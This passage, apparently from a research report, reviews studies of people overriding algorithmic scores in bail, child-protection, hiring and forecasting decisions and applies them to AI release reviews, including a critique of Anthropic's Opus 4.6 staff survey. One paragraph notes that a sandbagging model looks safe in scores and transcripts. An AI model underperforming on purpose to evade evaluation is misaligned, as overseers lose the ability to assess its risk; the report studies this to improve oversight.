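Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records, which covered children whether or not the agency had investigated their families. This let them compare average harm in the trial's two groups directly. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that are associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. By comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child.

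The statistical evidence is modest. The p-value for the index was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and Grimon and Mills had specified its six components in advance but not the index itself. All six components moved in the right direction, but none was statistically significant on its own. The p-value for injuries was 0.068.

The teams did not simply follow the score. They investigated no more families overall, and no more of the children with high scores, than they did without it. The score summarised only the family's past contact with the agency, not the new report. A child with a long history might therefore score highly when the call described nothing that the law counts as abuse, and a child with no history might score low when the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate.

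The score seems to have helped teams choose better among these cases. Among children the teams did not investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available. As in the bail trial, random assignment gave both groups the same mix of cases, so less harm among the children not investigated suggests that teams with the score identified more of the children in danger. Investigators were also 5 percentage points more likely to find an injury when the team ordering the investigation had the score, on a base of 6%.

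In meeting notes, teams with the score more often mentioned other children in the household, custody, and whether a problem was new or recurring. Nearly all the benefit came from complex cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which let them focus more on the new report. They can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to think about history.

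Seeing the score may also have led the teams to investigate fewer low-scoring Black children. When teams could not see the score, they investigated these children far more often than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when they could see it. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so this result is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. As in Dane County, no group received decisions from the score alone, so this comparison depends on statistical modelling and not directly on random assignment.

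### Admissions officers and two competing scores

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether modelling choices that have nothing to do with an applicant affect who gets into a selective American university. They trained two models in the same way on slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

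The officers saw one score from 1 to 10, with no warning that another model disagreed. The experiment therefore tested whether people pass on the uncertainty in a score when no one tells them about it. Neither model was known to be inferior, so the experiment avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing some applicants' scores as worse than they were.

A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two models disagreed substantially. This contrasts with the online workers who adopted most of a language model's labels. The officers had essays, recommendation letters and other material that the models didn't use, and the university applied no cut-off to the scores.

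The experiment can't show whether admissions officers ignored only the arbitrary difference between the two scores, which is good judgment, or ignored the score altogether, which may not be. This is because every officer saw a score and nobody can say which admissions were correct. Similarly, a safety committee that reaches the same decision whichever of two benchmarks it sees may be wisely discounting noise, or it may have decided before seeing the results.

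### Why the results differ

Grimon and Mills counted harm, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated errors, and Lee and colleagues' admissions trial measured only whether decisions changed. The admissions result therefore does not show whether the score improved decisions, worsened them or had no effect on their quality.

The difference between the bail and child-protection results is more informative. In Dane County, the formula recommended a decision. In the group where the judge did not see the score, the formula would have recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge set it for 25%. Following the formula more closely would likely have led to more needless bail. In Colorado, the score came with no recommended decision, and the agency could investigate only a limited number of families. A team that used the score well could shift investigations from safe children to endangered ones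 without increasing the total.

The Colorado score also summarised hundreds of facts that teams would otherwise have had only minutes to look up. The Dane County ratings summarised far fewer, so the judge may have had less to gain from them. Working in teams may also have helped in Colorado, since Grimon and Mills note that the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge. But no trial varied these features at random, and chance may explain part of the difference, because one result was barely significant and the other came from interim data.

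The Colorado arrangement seems the better model for a safety review. The score would summarise what reviewers have no time to read, leaving them free to read other material.

### How effects change with repeated exposure

Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers, only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. The paper separates four effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for a transcript reviewer:

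| The reviewer | Dangerous transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| Has never seen the judge's labels | 70% |
| Sees them for the first time | 80% |
| Has seen them on every transcript for months | 65% |
| Has seen them for months and then loses them | 60% |

The immediate effect is the gain when the reviewer first sees the labels, here 10 points. The habituation effect is the change from first use to long use, here a loss of 15 points as she stops checking. The global effect of using the labels throughout is the sum of these two, a loss of 5 points. The skilling effect is the difference between a reviewer who has lost the labels and one who never had them, here a loss of 10 points because the first has fallen out of practice.

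A trial that shows each reviewer the labels on a random half of her transcripts can make the labels look helpful when they are harmful. After some months, she might catch 65% with the labels and 60% without them. The labels would appear to help by 5 points, although she would have caught 70% if she had never used them.

The proposed remedy is to randomise reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always see the score, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it on different dates. This "stepped double wedge" design can estimate all four effects without that bias, but its estimates are less precise because a trial has far fewer reviewers than cases.

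The Dane County trial randomised cases, so the judge moved back and forth between hearings with and without the score. If the judge had applied lessons from the score to cases without it, the two groups would have looked similar even though the score had changed decisions in both. An earlier analysis of the trial found no sign of this spillover, but the researchers acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

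In Colorado, the same workers also saw cases of both kinds. The benefit was similar for children first referred in each of the first three quarters of the trial, but absent for those first referred in the last. Grimon and Mills suspect that too little time had passed for hospital visits to show up in the last group. Workers might also have started paying less attention to the score, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

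### An equivalent trial for AI releases

Developers make too few release decisions to randomise them. If a company made 20 a year and showed its committee the automated scores in a random half, it would have only 100 decisions in each group after a decade. If 2% of releases were harmful, each group would include at most about two harmful releases.

A developer could randomise transcripts instead, showing reviewers the automated judge's label on some and hiding it on others. Selective labels are much less of a problem here, because specialists can read a transcript whatever label the reviewer gave it. A transcript can also go to two reviewers, one who sees the automated judge's label and one who doesn't, whereas a defendant gets only one first hearing. The groups with and without the label then contain the same dangerous transcripts.

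By the reasoning from the bail trial, specialists would need to read only the transcripts that reviewers flagged, which would save them most of their work. Reviewers either catch or miss each dangerous transcript, so every extra one they catch is one fewer missed. If specialists confirm 70 dangerous transcripts among those flagged by reviewers without labels and 80 among those flagged by reviewers with labels, the labels prevented 10 misses, even though nobody knows how many dangerous transcripts both groups overlooked.

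Getting those counts would still take a lot of reading. If 0.1% of transcripts were dangerous, each group would have to read 100,000 transcripts for the set to include 100 dangerous ones. Even then, if the two groups' misses were unrelated, a difference of 10 between their counts could be due to chance.

This trial would measure the effect of showing people a score, but a developer also needs to know whether people's changes to the score are right. For transcripts, this is simple to check without randomisation because the automated judge's original label is on record. Specialists can determine the correct label wherever a reviewer changed it, then subtract the number of wrong changes from the number of right ones. This method doesn't work for decisions to hold back a model because of selective labels, and with so few decisions, bounds like those from Dane County would be very wide.

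Randomising review panels would come closer to the real decision. Several panels could review the same file on a past model, some with the automated scores and some without, and each recommend release or a hold. Comparing their recommendations would show how much the scores affect decisions, as in the admissions experiment. To judge which panels were right, the developer would need models with a known record in public use. That excludes every model it withheld, and panel members might recognise the ones it released. To measure habituation, the developer would also have to keep panels in the trial for months and give them the scores at different dates.

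Like the laboratory participants, panel members would have little to lose, since their recommendations wouldn't delay a real release. The trial could also miss sandbagging, because a model that sandbags looks safe in both the scores and the transcripts. Panels with and without the scores might then both recommend releasing it, and the trial would show no difference.

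## Records of overrides in scoring systems already in use

Courts, child-protection agencies and businesses have used scores for years, and their records include many thousands of cases in which someone overrode one. Most of these records are missing some outcomes because of the decisions themselves, a problem called selective labels. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant despite a good score on a hiring test never finds out how that applicant would have done. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes, and every method relies on an assumption that may be false.

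### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a score from 1 to 20 to the workers who answer its child-abuse hotline. Two models used county records to predict whether the county would remove a child from home and whether someone would report the family again. Workers saw the higher of the two predictions when they decided whether to order an investigation. The county later discovered that its software had miscalculated some of the scores, mainly because database queries had returned zeros in place of recorded facts.

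Because of the accident, workers saw wrong scores, which researchers could not ethically have shown them on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared calls for which workers had seen similar scores but should have seen different ones. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

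Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. If they had just followed the displayed score, these shares would have been about the same. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county went on to offer services to more than half of the investigated families in this range whose score was too low, but only 15% of the other investigated families.

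Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated those calls noticeably less often only when the displayed score was in the highest range. If the predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all calls the software placed under this rule and 57% of those it placed there by mistake. Some families in the second group may have needed an investigation for other reasons, but workers clearly did not catch every false alarm.

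The comparison assumes that the fault changed only the displayed score. A false zero can lower a family's score only if the family has something on file, so the fault affected some kinds of family more than others. Callers may also have described more alarming situations in those families, and workers might have investigated 60% of them without looking at the score. The results therefore show that low scores did not mislead workers much, but not that workers noticed the scores were wrong. Workers did pay some attention to the scores, because they investigated 71% of the calls that truly belonged under the approval rule, up from 58% of comparable calls before the tool existed.

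The recalculated scores may also include facts the county learned only later, such as who had harmed the child. If an investigation uncovered some of those facts, the investigation itself could make the call's original score look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

The paper attributes the workers' success partly to their access to the county's original records and the caller's statements. The workers had also learned the job before the score was introduced, so newer staff might do worse. A developer that finds a fault in a safety test could similarly correct the old scores and check whether reviewers had already adjusted their estimates in the right direction.

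### Bail judges at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm. The data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for new crimes, and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or roughly equal numbers of each.

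Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, to separate skill from strictness. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Suppose judges who release 90% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct in 13% of those they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 13.5%. Extending that trend to 100% gives an estimate of 14% for all low-scoring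 defendants, including those in jail.

By this method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The average judge's choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Algorithms of this kind are fairly weak predictors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial scoring systems scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

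Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. Of the 83% of defendants who were released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so judges were detaining the safer people. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the rate among detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. The comparison with the algorithm is more certain, because the 2.4-point difference has a standard error of only 0.5 points.

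The method depends on extending the line correctly. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without random assignment, that share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The method also assumes that judges were trying to prevent the misconduct that the researchers counted. The law in that city allowed judges to consider nothing else, but they might have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society made almost no difference, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

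Judges can also influence what defendants do after release. The better judges were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, so they may have prevented some misconduct instead of predicting it better. A safety reviewer who adds safeguards to a release could likewise seem good at spotting safe models when she has actually made them safer.

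The Dane County trial produced a more favorable result for its one judge partly because it counted needless bail as an error, so the judge got credit for being more lenient than the formula. Comparing judges at a fixed release rate removes that credit and measures only whether they detained the right people. A developer would need to check whether its own committee holds back the right models and the right number of them.

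### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) compares managers who often overrode a hiring test with managers who rarely did. It covers 15 companies that introduced an online test for a routine service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Introducing the test increased the length of stay by about 25%, so the ratings were useful.

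Hoffman and colleagues counted one override for each pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated person and passed over the higher-rated one. They divided the total by the largest number possible for the same applicants and number of hires. For example, suppose a manager has two jobs to fill and five applicants, three rated green and two rated yellow, with green the higher rating. If she hires one of each, she has passed over two greens for a yellow, which counts as 2 overrides. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have counted as 6, so her override rate is a third. The average rate was 22%, across about 3,700 groups of applicants.

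Managers whose override rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even when the researchers compared managers at the same site and adjusted for the applicants' ratings. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew better, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

The companies did not record job offers, so if every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show an override. But the result was similar among groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely.

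The comparison also assumes that applicant pools with similar ratings were equally good. A manager with unusually weak green applicants might be right to hire yellow ones, and her workers might still leave early. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer, which is stronger evidence that the managers had chosen badly.

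Hoffman and colleagues found no link between the length of the delay before hiring and the quality of the worker. They checked because people still willing to take a job months later may be unusually keen on it, which would make passed-over applicants look better than they were. In the six companies that measured output per hour, there was also no sign that frequent overriders hired more productive workers, as would be expected if managers were sacrificing length of service for productivity.

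Some of the overrides may have been right despite these results. A manager who makes ten overrides might be right about the two she feels surest of and wrong about most of the rest. In that case, limiting the number of overrides could work better than forbidding them, provided managers can tell which of their exceptions are strongest.

### Sales forecasts that people adjust

Sales forecasts largely avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because a company learns how much it sold regardless of what anyone predicted. It can therefore measure forecast value added, the change in error that a human adjustment produces. Suppose software predicts sales of 100 units, a planner raises the forecast to 110, and the company sells 120. Her adjustment reduces the error from 20 to 10. Raising the forecast to 150 would have increased the error to 30, even though she was right that sales would be higher. An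 adjustment reduces the error only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the original error.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners adjusted the software's forecasts to allow for exceptional circumstances. In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help the most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A likely reason is that planners made large changes when they knew something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small changes when a forecast just looked a little wrong.

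Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and they more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues interpret this as a general bias towards optimism. In a safety review, an optimistic adjustment lowers the estimated risk, so the equivalent bias would lead to too many releases.

Comparing the two forecasts with the same sales figure assumes that the forecast did not affect sales. But a company that lowers its forecast may stock too few units and run out, and its low sales will make the lower forecast look accurate. This could explain part of the advantage of downward adjustments. AI developers have a similar problem. If a reviewer raises a model's estimated risk and the company adds safeguards in response, the model may cause little harm, which would make the reviewer's estimate look too high even if it was right.

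Small adjustments have a poor record, which complicates the case for letting reviewers move a risk estimate within a narrow band. The band is useful if reviewers would otherwise ignore the estimate, but if they already use it, small changes may only make it less accurate. Near a release threshold, even a small change can reverse the decision, so a developer could ask for a specific reason whenever an adjustment moves the estimate across the threshold.

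### What the better judges did with extra information

Extra information that the algorithm lacked helped some bail judges and seems to have made others worse. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those likely to do worse than the algorithm and those with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a low override rate was not a sign of skill, unlike in the hiring study. Experience, law degrees and political party did not distinguish the groups either. The only clear difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

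To find out where the difference came from, the researchers trained one model to imitate each group's decisions, using only facts the algorithm had. The two models performed almost equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The two groups therefore seem to have used the shared facts in much the same way, but differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

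The worse judges put too much weight on missing telephone numbers and out-of-state addresses, which were weak predictors of risk, and too little on warning signs that court staff had noted. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

The worse judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while free on bail, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all judges, there was no detectable fall in misconduct to justify the extra detentions.

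These comparisons are only suggestive, because the better group included any judge with more than about a 10% chance of beating the algorithm. Still, they qualify the broken-leg argument, since a fact the score leaves out helps only if the reviewer knows how much it matters. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had the facts that were missing from the score's inputs and already knew how to use them. A safety reviewer who finds that a test recorded crashes as failures is in a similar position. A reviewer who has just read about an alarming incident with another company's model is more like the judge after the violent arrest, unless the two models share the weakness that caused the incident.

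### Blame and the pressure to release

People may follow or override a score to protect themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges running in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra scrutiny before the election affected the judges' decisions without making them noticeably more accurate.

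The economist Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges are more willing to be lenient when a recommendation would reduce the blame they face for a mistake.

In an AI company, a score below the release threshold could offer staff the same protection. If the model later causes harm, those who released it can point to the score, while a reviewer who wants to delay release has to rely on her own judgment to justify it. That would discourage overrides towards caution. Such overrides can be worthwhile even when most of them are mistaken. Fear of blame might also discourage overrides towards release, but only if people outside the team can see that the score was bad.

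Allegheny County required workers to get a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring family uninvestigated, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. An AI developer could require extra approval to release a model when its safety scores weigh against release, and let any reviewer with a concern delay a release while others look into it. The extra approval would help only if the person giving it was under less pressure to release the model than the person asking for it.

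### How many decisions it takes to judge a reviewer

The judges in the bail study handled an average of about 610 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues still considered their estimates too imprecise to measure any one judge's performance reliably. They could estimate only what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm. Skill did persist, in that if a judge's early cases suggested she was one percentage point worse than the algorithm, she was on average 0.69 points worse in her later cases.

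A committee making 20 release decisions a year would need about 30 years to reach 610, and serious harm from a released model is probably much rarer than misconduct was in the bail cases. A developer therefore can't learn from its release decisions alone which of its reviewers make good overrides. Reviewers would build up a record of correcting labels on transcripts much faster, but someone good at that may still be poor at deciding whether to release a model.

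Feedback on releases is also slow. The companies in the hiring study often knew within months that a worker had not lasted, while harm from an AI model may appear much later, or its victims may never connect it to the model. Faster feedback would help but may not remove bias. Sales planners could repeatedly compare their forecasts with actual sales, and they were still too optimistic.

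## Staff surveys and expert panels in place of test scores

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer rule out a capability. When a developer's tests are saturated, reviewers have no informative score to adjust, so the developer may ask people what they think the model can do. Anthropic did this in early 2026, before it released Claude Opus 4.6.

### The survey of 16 staff

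Anthropic's safety policy at the time included a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company worries that such models could speed up AI progress so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk stop working.

Anthropic had built automated tests to show that a model was below this threshold, but Opus 4.6 exceeded the limits on most of them. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), it scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have been evidence that it couldn't match an entry-level researcher. In another test, it used experimental software to make a piece of code run 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. High scores on these short tasks did not show that the model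 could do a researcher's job, but they meant that Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule it out.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who judged whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This one also included people from general research and infrastructure, although Anthropic acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. Anthropic did not decide in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing AI R&D-4.

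| First answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely, even with three months of improvements | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Several of the five who did not answer "unlikely" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 of 16.

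Staff also said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and didn't understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. The company called the case for this conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross it.

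The decision had a limited effect on the release. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard, which it already applied to the model, and to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Because the result was so uncertain, Anthropic prepared such a report anyway. The survey mattered more later in February, when the company used it as its main evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

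### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found the evidence in this part of the Risk Report inadequate. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws partly on private material, including the survey questions. The lowest answer staff could give to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

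METR also objected to the survey's wording. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the next level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table with a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor staff to low estimates, much as an on-screen score anchors reviewers in laboratory experiments.

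Another problem was that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five people hard, but it saw only summaries of what they said. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi asked whether the messages had simply reminded people how important it was not to say yes.

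Even without any pressure, selective follow-up biases the count because it can change a yes to a no but never the reverse. Checking only the answers that an automated judge has flagged creates the same kind of bias. Nobody followed up with the 11 people who answered "unlikely". If one in ten of them had also misunderstood the question, about one might have changed to yes.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and Anthropic's Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR said it would be more accurate to report 15 answers of "under 50%" after follow-up and one missing answer.

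METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. The evidence from public use was not available before the release, so it supports Anthropic's conclusion but not the use of such a survey to decide whether to release a model.

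METR published two versions of its review. In the second, it assumes that Anthropic will correct its account of the missing answer and will say that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the software, a word the Risk Report had left out. These corrections would not change the survey itself. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, details of how long each person had used the model, and either an "under 1%" option or the freedom to enter any percentage. Anthropic could veto publication of the review but removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

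### What 16 answers of "under 50%" can establish

Suppose all 16 respondents think there is a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher. They would all answer "unlikely", and the result would look as reassuring as if they had all thought the chance was 0.1%, even though 40% is 40 times higher than a 1% limit.

The 16 staff members' probabilities can't be multiplied to get a tiny risk, because they were all giving opinions about one event, based on experience with the same model. Multiplying 0.5 by itself 16 times gives about 1 in 65,000, which is the chance of 16 separate events all happening.

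The sample is also too small to show what the rest of the staff think. If the 16 were a random sample and none answered yes, the 95% upper limit on the share of all technical staff who would answer yes is 17%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 respondents, again with none answering yes. With the original five yes answers, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 11% to 59%.

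None of these limits applies to the probability that the staff are right. Suppose that, before the survey, someone believes there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold (odds of 1 to 9). For a unanimous "unlikely" to reduce this to 1% (odds of 1 to 99), that result must be 11 times as likely when the model hasn't crossed as when it has. If staff would always unanimously answer "unlikely" when the model hasn't crossed, they must do so at most 9% of the time when it has.

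That would be easy if they made independent mistakes. Even if each person had a 70% chance of wrongly answering "unlikely", all 16 would do so only 0.3% of the time. But they may all be wrong for the same reason. Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on the code-speeding task with the experimental software as with Anthropic's standard setup, and staff who had never seen this might all underestimate the model. If there is a 20% chance of such a shared mistake, the survey reduces the risk only from 10% to about 2.2%.

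The result also depends heavily on the follow-up messages, because a few private conversations can reverse what the survey indicates. Suppose, using invented percentages, that each person has a 90% chance of answering "unlikely" about a model that has not crossed the threshold and a 50% chance about one that has, and that they answer independently. The original split of 11 to 5 would then be about five times as likely if the model had crossed the threshold, while a split of 16 to 0 would be about 12,000 times as likely if it had not.

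Apart from any flaws in how it was run, the survey asked about the wrong probability. Thezvi argued that a 10% chance of the model having crossed the capability threshold should be enough to apply the stronger safeguards, because the aim is to rule the capability out. By the earlier decision rule, 50% is the right cutoff only if needless caution and missed danger are equally bad. If missed danger is 50 times as bad, the right cutoff is about 2%. Thezvi still thought Anthropic was right to release the model. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, thought that relying on the survey went against the spirit of the company's original policy, and that keeping its original commitments would probably have required temporarily halting AI development.

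### Beliefs about productivity and measured productivity

Anthropic also asked staff how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 answered, removing one 700% answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

Based on its own trials, METR doubts that people can accurately estimate AI's effect on their work. In 2025, it had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

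That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence of how much Opus 4.6 helps. A later METR trial suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial would have underestimated the benefit. The earlier trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helps them.

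If Anthropic's staff overestimated the model's usefulness, as the programmers did, the survey would err towards caution, because they would also think the model was closer to replacing a researcher. But METR especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge how much it might improve with better software. Those guesses could be too low as well as too high.

METR still uses surveys. From February to April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they use AI tools at work. METR objected to the Anthropic survey's design and to how much depended on it.

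Anthropic had a more direct measurement for biological weapons. It asked experts with PhDs to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who had help from Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical mistakes out of a possible 18. This was above both Anthropic's limit of 1.8 and its previous limit of 4.5, which put the model on the safe side of each. An earlier group helped by Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, but it had four days instead of three. This trial also had few participants and an artificial task, but it measured what people did with the model instead of what they believed about it.

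For AI research, a developer could give the model week-long projects that entry-level researchers had already completed, then have experts grade both versions without knowing which was which. It could also measure whether AI progress is speeding up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring progress, establishing its usual rate, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. METR likewise recommended tracking how efficiently developers turn computing power into better models. Anthropic already tracks such a measure and thought progress had been fairly steady, though it had low confidence in the result. However, a trend can change only once acceleration has begun, whereas the survey asked what would be possible three months ahead.

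### The IDEA protocol

When nobody can measure a risk, a developer can ask for opinions more carefully than Anthropic did. Structured elicitation is a set of methods for getting numerical estimates from experts while limiting their influence on each other. One such method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), is a modified form of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s.

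First, each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a best guess, along with the lowest and highest values they find plausible. A facilitator then shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses what the question means, what the evidence is and why they disagree. The experts don't have to reach a consensus. Each makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by averaging.

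Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a model could replace an entry-level researcher:

| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1% |
| B | 5% | 3% |
| C | 40% | 5% |
| **Average** | **15.2%** | **3%** |

Expert C had assumed that a senior colleague would check the model's work every day, and Expert A had not known about the experimental software. The discussion corrected both mistakes. Anthropic's method would not have corrected them. All three first estimates were below 50%, so each expert would have answered "unlikely" and nobody would have followed up.

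The formula for combining the estimates can also decide the result. Suppose 15 of 16 people say 0.5% and one says 30%. The mean is 2.3% and the median is 0.5%, so with a threshold of 2%, a developer would have reason to strengthen safeguards if it used the mean but not if it used the median. The median gives almost no weight to the dissenter, who may be confused or may be the only one who knows an important fact. A developer should therefore choose the formula before seeing the answers and find out why the dissenter disagrees.

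Structured elicitation can still produce biased estimates. If all the experts work for the developer, they may share blind spots and an interest in a low estimate. Discussion can also pull people towards a confident colleague's estimate, so the experts give their first estimates before it starts.

Expert panels can also be slow. A traditional three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A study that began when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 would have ended around the time Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, in which it judged that model no more capable than the company's best. IDEA needs only two rounds of estimates, but a developer would still have to recruit experts and prepare the questions well before it finished testing a model.

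### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, use expert panels to interpret test scores instead of replacing them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to do this. Researchers first choose a scenario, such as criminals using AI in a ransomware attack, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. They estimate the harm without AI as

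expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

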